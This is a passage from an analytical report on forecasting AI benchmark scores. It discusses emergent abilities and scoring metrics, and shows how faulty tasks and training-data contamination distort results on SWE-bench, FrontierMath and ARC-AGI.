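In the random selection, the network had usually been trained on a result for the same model and task with a slightly different prompt, so it only had to interpolate. Forecasters need to predict the scores of larger models, and the error on those was several times as large. The network also had no built-in S-shaped curve for extrapolating beyond the model sizes in its training data. The variation explained rose from 15% to 57% when the researchers chose between versions of the network using a tenth of the PaLM results, which a forecaster would not have before the model existed.

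Tasks known for sudden jumps were only slightly harder to predict in the random selection, with 94% of the variation explained compared with 95% for the others. The network could infer a jump from results for a similar model or prompt, but this doesn't help with the first model to make the jump.

### Why averages are easier to predict

Owen's errors for single tasks were three times his error for the aggregate. Part of the reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on n tasks are independent and of similar size, the error of the average shrinks by a factor of √n. BIG-bench Hard has about two dozen tasks, so an error of 18 points would shrink to a little under 4. Owen's figure of 6 suggests that some of the error is shared, as it would be if one family of models was better than its compute implied on many tasks at once. (The calculation is rough, because the two figures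 may not cover the same tasks.)

Averaging across tasks also changes the shape of the curve. If ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100%, with the jumps spread evenly over a hundredfold increase in compute, the average rises in ten steps of 10 points. A line through the first five steps would predict the rest quite well, but it wouldn't show which task would jump next. Mixing easy and hard items within one test has the same effect. The average is useful for tracking general progress, but much less useful for predicting whether the next model will manage a particular task.

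### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Sudden gains on single tasks led to a long dispute. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task, scores for GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scores for LaMDA models did the same at 10²³. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example in its prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and suggested a different one. PaLM later scored above chance with an architecture similar to GPT-3's and about eight times the compute.

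Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the way researchers score the answers creates most of these jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and it earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, its chance of a mark is the single-step probability raised to the tenth power:

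| Each step correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises 19 points, from 80% to 99%, the share of solved problems rises by about 80 points. Below 80%, improvement is almost invisible in the share of solved problems. A model that gets half its steps right would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such problems, and so would a much worse model.

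Their mathematical version starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's average prediction error on text, called its loss, falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants, the chance of getting one token right is exp(−(c/N)^a). The chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is then

exp(−L(c/N)^a)

In this formula, an answer of L tokens shifts the curve towards larger models by a factor of L^(1/a). If a is 0.5, for example, a model must be 100 times as large to be as accurate on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. Researchers who test a limited range of sizes may therefore see the gentle upper part of the one-token curve and the steep middle of the ten-token curve.

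Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models scored slightly above chance.

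Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Both metrics were very common, which makes this finding less striking. Ye and colleagues retained 93% of the data when they kept only results scored by exact match, multiple-choice grade or one measure of word overlap. LaMDA's results are better evidence, because its jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities.

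### What the metric does not explain

The ten-step calculation shows how steady improvement can look sudden, but it does not explain why accuracy per step improves or predict when it will reach 90%. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as a partial explanation, and found that loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks improved while the scores were still flat. They objected that this did not let them predict where the scores would start to rise. They also noted that jumps occur on many classification tasks, which require a single choice rather than a long chain of correct steps.

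Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through each stage of scoring. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the others. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 2% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model that gives the correct option 4% will get the question right if the wrong option stays at 3%, but not if it rises to 5%.

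On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the correct answer with the wrong options, and converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because that score also depends on the wrong options. A smoother metric can therefore remove a visible jump and still be hard to predict.

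Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, against pre-training loss. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all begin to improve only when the loss falls below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The retrieval task is a clear counterexample to the claim that every jump comes from the metric, but it is unclear how many benchmark tasks resemble it.

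The dispute is partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the term should cover an ability that looks sudden under a pass-or-fail metric but gradual under a finer one. In practice, a forecaster needs to know whether anyone has the finer measurements. A developer who records accuracy per step can anticipate the rise from 50% to 80%, while someone who relies on a tracker sees only the final scores. For a user who needs all ten steps to be right, the change from 11% to 90% is real whichever metric one prefers. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

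### Tested predictions from 2025 and 2026

The models in these studies are now several generations old. More recently, researchers have mostly examined when results from small models can be used to predict those of large ones, and their findings vary a lot. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on the relation between pre-training loss and task scores in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

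A team at Apple got much better results by controlling those changes. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models with one architecture, a fixed mixture of data and 20 tokens per parameter. They predicted the score Q directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this formula is a Gompertz curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%. It has the same form as the all-tokens-correct formula above, although they chose it because it fitted the data. If a model scores 20% and another with ten times the compute scores 30%, the formula predicts about 41% after the next tenfold increase and 51% after the one after that.

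Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points. They also argue that predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score adds the errors of both stages.

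These errors are far below Owen's 18 points for single tasks, but Owen's test was harder because it extrapolated further and mixed models from different developers. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy. Their formula therefore predicts how scores continue to rise once they have started, and the test provides little evidence about when that rise will start. Their largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighth of GPT-3's compute, so the result may not carry over to the largest current models.

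How far a forecast extrapolates matters even within one family of models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the pass rate of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with progressively less. The pass rate is the share of problems solved within a set number of attempts. On the benchmark it tested, forecasts were useful if the smaller training runs came within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute. Beyond that, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

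*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this literature, calls the results mixed and concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. More hopefully, it reports that pre-training loss matches capability across changes in size, architecture and training settings as long as the training data stay the same. That condition can hold in a developer's own experiments but not in a tracker that compares rival companies' models.

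Most leading developers no longer publish their models' training compute, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) starts from a model's release date. It predicts the scores of AI agents, systems that use tools over many steps, on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks. It first uses the release date to predict an Elo rating, a single measure of ability based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then predicts the benchmark score from that rating. This method came second among those the paper backtested. The paper's forecasts for software and cybersecurity tasks assume a deliberately simple set of tools and at most 50 messages per attempt, so better software around the same model could exceed them. These forecasts also depend on how soon better models will arrive, an uncertainty that predicting from training compute avoids.

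## SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath: telling saturation from faulty questions

Anyone who forecasts a benchmark score assumes that correct answers will be marked correct. If some are marked wrong, scores level off early, and the plateau can look like a limit of AI systems. SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, both had many faults of this kind. Auditors found most of them long after people had begun plotting the scores.

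### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a user's report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later dealt with. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A scoring program then runs tests that the system can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and are rerun to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The system solves the task only if every test passes.

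When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best system its creators tried solved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024, the top systems on its leaderboard had reached 20%. OpenAI, which used the benchmark to judge how well its models could work on their own, suspected that faulty tasks were lowering the scores. In one task, the AI system is told that a software library ignores a certain setting. To pass the hidden test, its code must produce a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers agreed on in a discussion the system never sees.

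OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had three software developers from a pool of 93 review each of 1,699 tasks, and dropped a task if any of its three reviewers reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the original 1,699 tasks, and found the description too vague in 38.3%. OpenAI chose 500 of the surviving tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

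GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. A tracker that joined the two sets into one line would show performance doubling even though the model had not changed. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which could explain some of the increase, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length.

Changes in the software around a model can break a series just as badly. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with different ones. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a February 2026 upgrade to Epoch's testing software raised scores so much that its default chart now omits all earlier results. Some developers also left out tasks that would not run on their computers. OpenAI,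 for example, tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could correspond to between about 72% and 76% on the full set.

### Two estimates of the error rate

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the Verified tasks were still faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved, the total would be 10%. By this estimate, a perfect system would score between 90% and 95%.

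OpenAI did a larger audit after progress slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, reports on 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

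| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. That is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate, even though they judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much a programmer should infer from the surrounding code, and the two audits looked at different selections of tasks.

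If no system could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and the slowdown would disappear. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then be a gain of 1.25 in log-odds, which is fast progress for six months, compared with 0.35 if the maximum is 100%.

In April 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview* called this a huge jump from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Mythos solved about 470 tasks, so even if it solved all 418 in which the auditors found no flaw, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. The plateau near 80% was therefore not the ceiling, and forecasts of 88% for the end of 2025 were only a few months too early.

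### How contamination raises scores

A system can pass an unfair test by luck, by following the habits of the project's programmers, or by recalling an answer it has seen before. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a system's training data, is a serious risk for SWE-bench because all the projects and their fixes are public.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a setting of that name in a later version.

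OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini recited both when given only the task's identification number.

Memorized answers can raise a benchmark score without any improvement in programming ability. Suppose a system solves 355 of the 418 sound tasks and has memorized enough to pass 25 of the 82 flawed ones, for a score of 76%. Its successor is no better at programming but has memorized more of the answers and passes 65 of the flawed tasks, which raises the score to 84%. A forecaster who sees only the totals would mistake those eight points for progress. Memorization can also help on the sound tasks, which would raise the score further.

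OpenAI's evidence shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added. Anthropic tried to measure this effect for Mythos. According to a summary of its report titled *SWE-bench*, a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement. This is useful evidence, though Anthropic was using one of its own models to assess another.

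Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. They came from three projects that supply only 95 of the 500 tasks, but the result is a reason to doubt that a 94% score means 94% of the fixes are usable.

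### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete Pro fix from memory. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

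If all of those tasks were impossible, no system could score much above 70%, yet the best one had reached 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks have lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Lenient testing was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Another 24.7% have other faults, mostly ones that can cause a correct solution to fail. A system that failed all of these other tasks would score at most 75.3%, so the record-holder must have passed at least 36 of them.

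An audit can't give a forecaster the ceiling directly, because systems still pass many broken tasks, meaning tasks that are unfair or badly checked. The share of broken tasks roughly shows how much of the score is unreliable, but to find the ceiling, the auditors would also have to estimate how often solutions to each broken task pass.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its corrected problems

FrontierMath should suffer less from contamination, because Epoch AI keeps almost all of its problems private. Tier 4 is its hardest part and began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, two of them public. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions that a program can check, so guessing scores close to zero. These are some of the scores since then, with the number of solved problems worked out from the percentages where necessary:

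| Date | Private problems | Model | Score | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 48 (original) | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 |
| Late 2025 | 48 (original) | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 |
| Late 2025 | 48 (original) | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 |
| Early 2026 | 48 (original) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 |
| June 2026 | 41 (corrected) | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 31 |
| June 2026 | 41 (corrected) | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 |
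| September 2026 | 41 (corrected) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. The next three come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Both June scores are in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a rounded 98% and describes the tier as saturated. The more exact figure is in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Later in September, henry (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last remaining problem, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

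The jump between early 2026 and June is hard to interpret because Epoch AI replaced the problem set in between. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which two are public.

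If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the old ceiling would have been a score of 62%. The midpoint of the S-curve would then have been 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would already have been past it. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have placed the same score in the lower half of the curve.

Scores from before and after the correction also can't be compared directly. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If none of those 18 was among the seven removed problems, it would score 44% on the remaining 41 without solving anything new. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems before and now solved them, it would score 73%. The log-odds rise by 2.5 from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to Claude Fable 5's 88%, and the correction alone could account for up to 1.5 of that.

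The remedy is to run older models on the new set. Epoch AI did this for some of them, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the ranking stayed broadly the same. A stable ranking reassures anyone choosing between models, but it doesn't fix a forecast of dates, which depends on the scores themselves.

The old series had smaller breaks too. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because some had begun to run out. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points. It could regrade the old answers to one, but had to rerun the other, and did so only for models that had scored above 10%. Technical failures also lowered scores. For example, three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 problems were marked wrong because the connection to the model kept failing.

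### Hard problems and wrong answer keys

A problem that no model has solved looks the same on a tracker whether it is very hard or has a wrong answer key. Epoch AI ran into this difficulty when it tried to estimate how much of Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of FrontierMath, the models of October 2025 could solve.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled all of Epoch AI's runs on the benchmark. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems, but 57% had been solved at least once. Additional attempts helped less and less. A second GPT-5 run added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that the share solved would level off below 70% even if every model were run endlessly. It allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which it considered cautious because it knew of uncorrected errors in only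 2%, and concluded that the other 20% were probably out of reach for current models.

Eight months later it had corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, as the May review suggested, and 70% were within reach, the two shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so few sound problems, if any, would have been out of reach. This arithmetic is rough, because the 70% was a generous guess and a model might sometimes produce the recorded answer to a faulty problem, but it shows how underestimating the error rate can make a benchmark seem to have more hard problems left than it does.

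Private problems allow a better test for contamination. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from that access, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI found the opposite, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On Tiers 1 to 3, the score was higher where OpenAI had the solutions (52%) than where it did not (42%). Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 result makes large-scale memorisation unlikely, but with so few problems it can't rule out a small effect.

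### An index of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues try to detect saturation from leaderboard scores alone. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models score too close together for the test to reliably tell them apart, and those scores are near the highest value the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Ott and colleagues defined the two terms by a halt in the best score over time, whereas these definitions compare several models at one moment.

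The index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test items n. It first estimates the random error in the gap between the two scores:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

With α = 1, this is the ordinary sampling error for two independent scores. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which replaces n by its square root, so that the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't dominate the results. The next steps are to divide the gap by the error and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

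R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top scores are close together compared with the noise. Values from 0.01 up to 0.3 count as low saturation, those from 0.7 as high and those from 0.9 as very high.

Suppose the best score on a 500-item test is 80% and the fifth-best is 77%. With α = 0.5, the formula treats the test as if it had about 22 items. The error is 12.3 points, R is 0.24 and the index is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With the same test and scores but α = 1, the error is 2.6 points, R is 1.16 and the index is 0.26, which is low saturation.

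When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks stayed mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring that a particular one has saturated. Even the "low" value in the example doesn't mean that the benchmark can separate the models. The usual 95% standard requires a gap of 1.96 times the error, which corresponds to an index of only 0.02.

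The formula's lack of a term for the ceiling is a more serious problem for forecasting. The researchers use the best score so far as a stand-in, so the leading model is always at the ceiling by construction. MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, gets an index of 0.92 with its top five models between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of several skills, gets 0.99 with scores around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise that LiveBench has probably stagnated, but they have to look at the scores to see this. The index doesn't show whether the missing 21 points reflect hard questions, faulty ones or an ordinary pause in progress.

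### Age, size and secrecy across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks in current use. They found high or very high saturation on 29, including 14 rated very high. The share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, although the study's regression linked saturation to both age and test size.

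The effect of test size comes partly from the formula. More items reduce the error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores are identical. The smaller error lets large tests detect smaller differences, but a lower index doesn't show that their scores take longer to reach the ceiling.

Benchmarks with private questions did not clearly last longer than public ones. Secrecy prevents systems from memorising the answers, which can inflate scores on public tests, but systems can still become better at the task, as happened on FrontierMath. The evidence is also limited, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four had been saturated, a standard 95% interval for the true saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

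Benchmarks with known quality problems were saturated more often, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others. People have had longer to find faults in older tests, so this comparison can't show whether faults cause scores to bunch together. Several tests written by experts, including ARC-AGI, were less saturated than expected for their age.

The study compares old benchmarks with young ones at a single moment and doesn't follow any of them over time. It also required an up-to-date leaderboard, which excludes tests that people abandoned after the scores stopped moving. A benchmark can also leave the saturated group quickly. If a new model scored 93.9% on the 500-item test in the example, and the fifth-best score became 78%, the index would fall from 0.94 to 0.08. Scores on SWE-bench Verified jumped by about that much within two months.

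### Predicting saturation from task lengths

Leaderboard scores alone don't show how much harder the remaining items are. For software tasks, the time a person needs to complete them gives some indication. One proposal is to predict the upper part of the SWE-bench curve from the distribution of these times, assuming that the length of task AI systems can handle keeps growing exponentially.

Suppose task length plays the part of item difficulty, so that a system solves every task shorter than some length h and no longer ones. If the logarithms of the task lengths follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

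S = Φ((ln h − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. When h grows exponentially, ln h rises in a straight line, so the score traces a symmetric S-curve over time.

Brand and Denain report that human reviewers estimated about 39% of SWE-bench Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. The reviewers estimated that another 8% would take one to four hours and only three tasks would take longer. A normal curve that matches the first two shares has a median of 19 minutes and a σ of 0.86. The score would be 50% when h is 19 minutes, 80% when it is 39 minutes and 95% when it is 78 minutes. If h doubled every six months, the score would take six months to rise from 80% to 95%.

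Real systems fail some short tasks and solve some long ones, which stretches the curve. The LessWrong commenter who remarked on the Mythos score had allowed for this in an analysis that estimated 50% time horizons (the length of task that a system completes half the time) from scores. The analysis used task lengths estimated from the times at which programmers saved their work. By this method, the increase from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours, or about two and a half doublings. The simple version above gives less than one doubling for the same two scores.

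The task lengths are one source of this disagreement. METR had engineers fix four tasks that reviewers had estimated would take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole distribution, but errors of that size would change its spread considerably.

The number of doublings also depends on the benchmark's ceiling. If faulty tasks capped scores at 95%, the step from 80.8% to 93.9% would be 1.5 doublings in the simple version instead of 0.8. The commenter in *Claude Mythos system card preview* had left the analysis unpublished for this reason. They believed that the benchmark would saturate well below 100% and that without a known limit the horizons "could really be anything".

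A forecaster could in principle use the same curve to detect a slowdown, by fitting it to the lower scores and checking whether later scores rise as fast as it predicts. If ability keeps growing steadily, the upper half of the curve should mirror the lower half, and if growth slows, the upper half should take longer. But faulty tasks also delay the upper half, and contamination can bring it forward. One audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws in 82 tasks, and systems have passed most of them anyway, so either effect could be larger there than the slowdown a forecaster is looking for.

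## ARC-AGI: years of low scores followed by rapid rises

Faulty tasks made it hard to tell where the SWE-bench and FrontierMath curves would level off. With ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people, it is hard to predict when scores will start to rise. General-purpose AI models scored close to zero on each version at first, then improved enormously within months. On the oldest version, the low scores lasted four years.

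### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

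In the sample puzzle in *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the first grid is black except for a few single coloured squares. In the second grid, every blue square has gained four orange neighbours, one on each side, and every red square has gained four yellow ones, one at each corner. Squares of other colours haven't changed. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help with new ones.

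ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 on the first version. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Players aren't told the goal or what the controls do, and later levels require them to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

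The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, says that humans can solve 100% of the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. However, OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### The scores on each version

On ARC-AGI-1, general language models and programs built specially for ARC contests progressed very differently. The figures below come from Chollet and colleagues and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

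| Date | System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First contest winner | Contest program | 20% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | General model | 0% |
| Late 2023 | MindsAI | Contest program | 33% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | General model | 5% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | General model | 18% |
| November 2024 | MindsAI | Contest program | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, $26 a puzzle | General model | 75.7% |
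| December 2024 | o3 preview, $4,560 a puzzle | General model | 87.5% |

The contest programs were scored on 100 private puzzles, GPT-3 on public ones, and the other models on a separate "semi-private" set, which is unpublished but has passed through companies' servers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) says that performance stayed below 20% until 2024, which is true of the general models but not of the contest programs.

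The leaderboard for general models had a $10,000 spending limit, so ARC Prize counted o3's 75.7% as the record there. The model's 87.5% run cost about $456,000 at the prices ARC Prize later used. The record for December 2024 is therefore either 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on the tracker's cost rules.

ARC-AGI-2 followed a similar path in much less time:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, released version | 3.0% |
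| Late 2025 | NVARC, contest winner, $0.20 a puzzle | 24.0% |
| July 2026 | Best score verified by ARC Prize | 92.5% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% |

The December result comes from a news report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the winning team's press release gives the same figure. Four teams passed 85%, which nobody had reached in the 2024 or 2025 contests.

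On ARC-AGI-3, these are scores on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard test conditions:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The log-odds on ARC-AGI-2 rose by about 5.1 a year from May 2025 to July 2026, compared with 1.16 a year on MATH after Minerva's jump in score.

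Developers also publish their own scores, which aren't comparable with these. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 using Strands' own software, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize leaves public-game results off that leaderboard because a system can be prepared for games its makers have already seen. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

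### Two harnesses and two scores for one model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model with two of them:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
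| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

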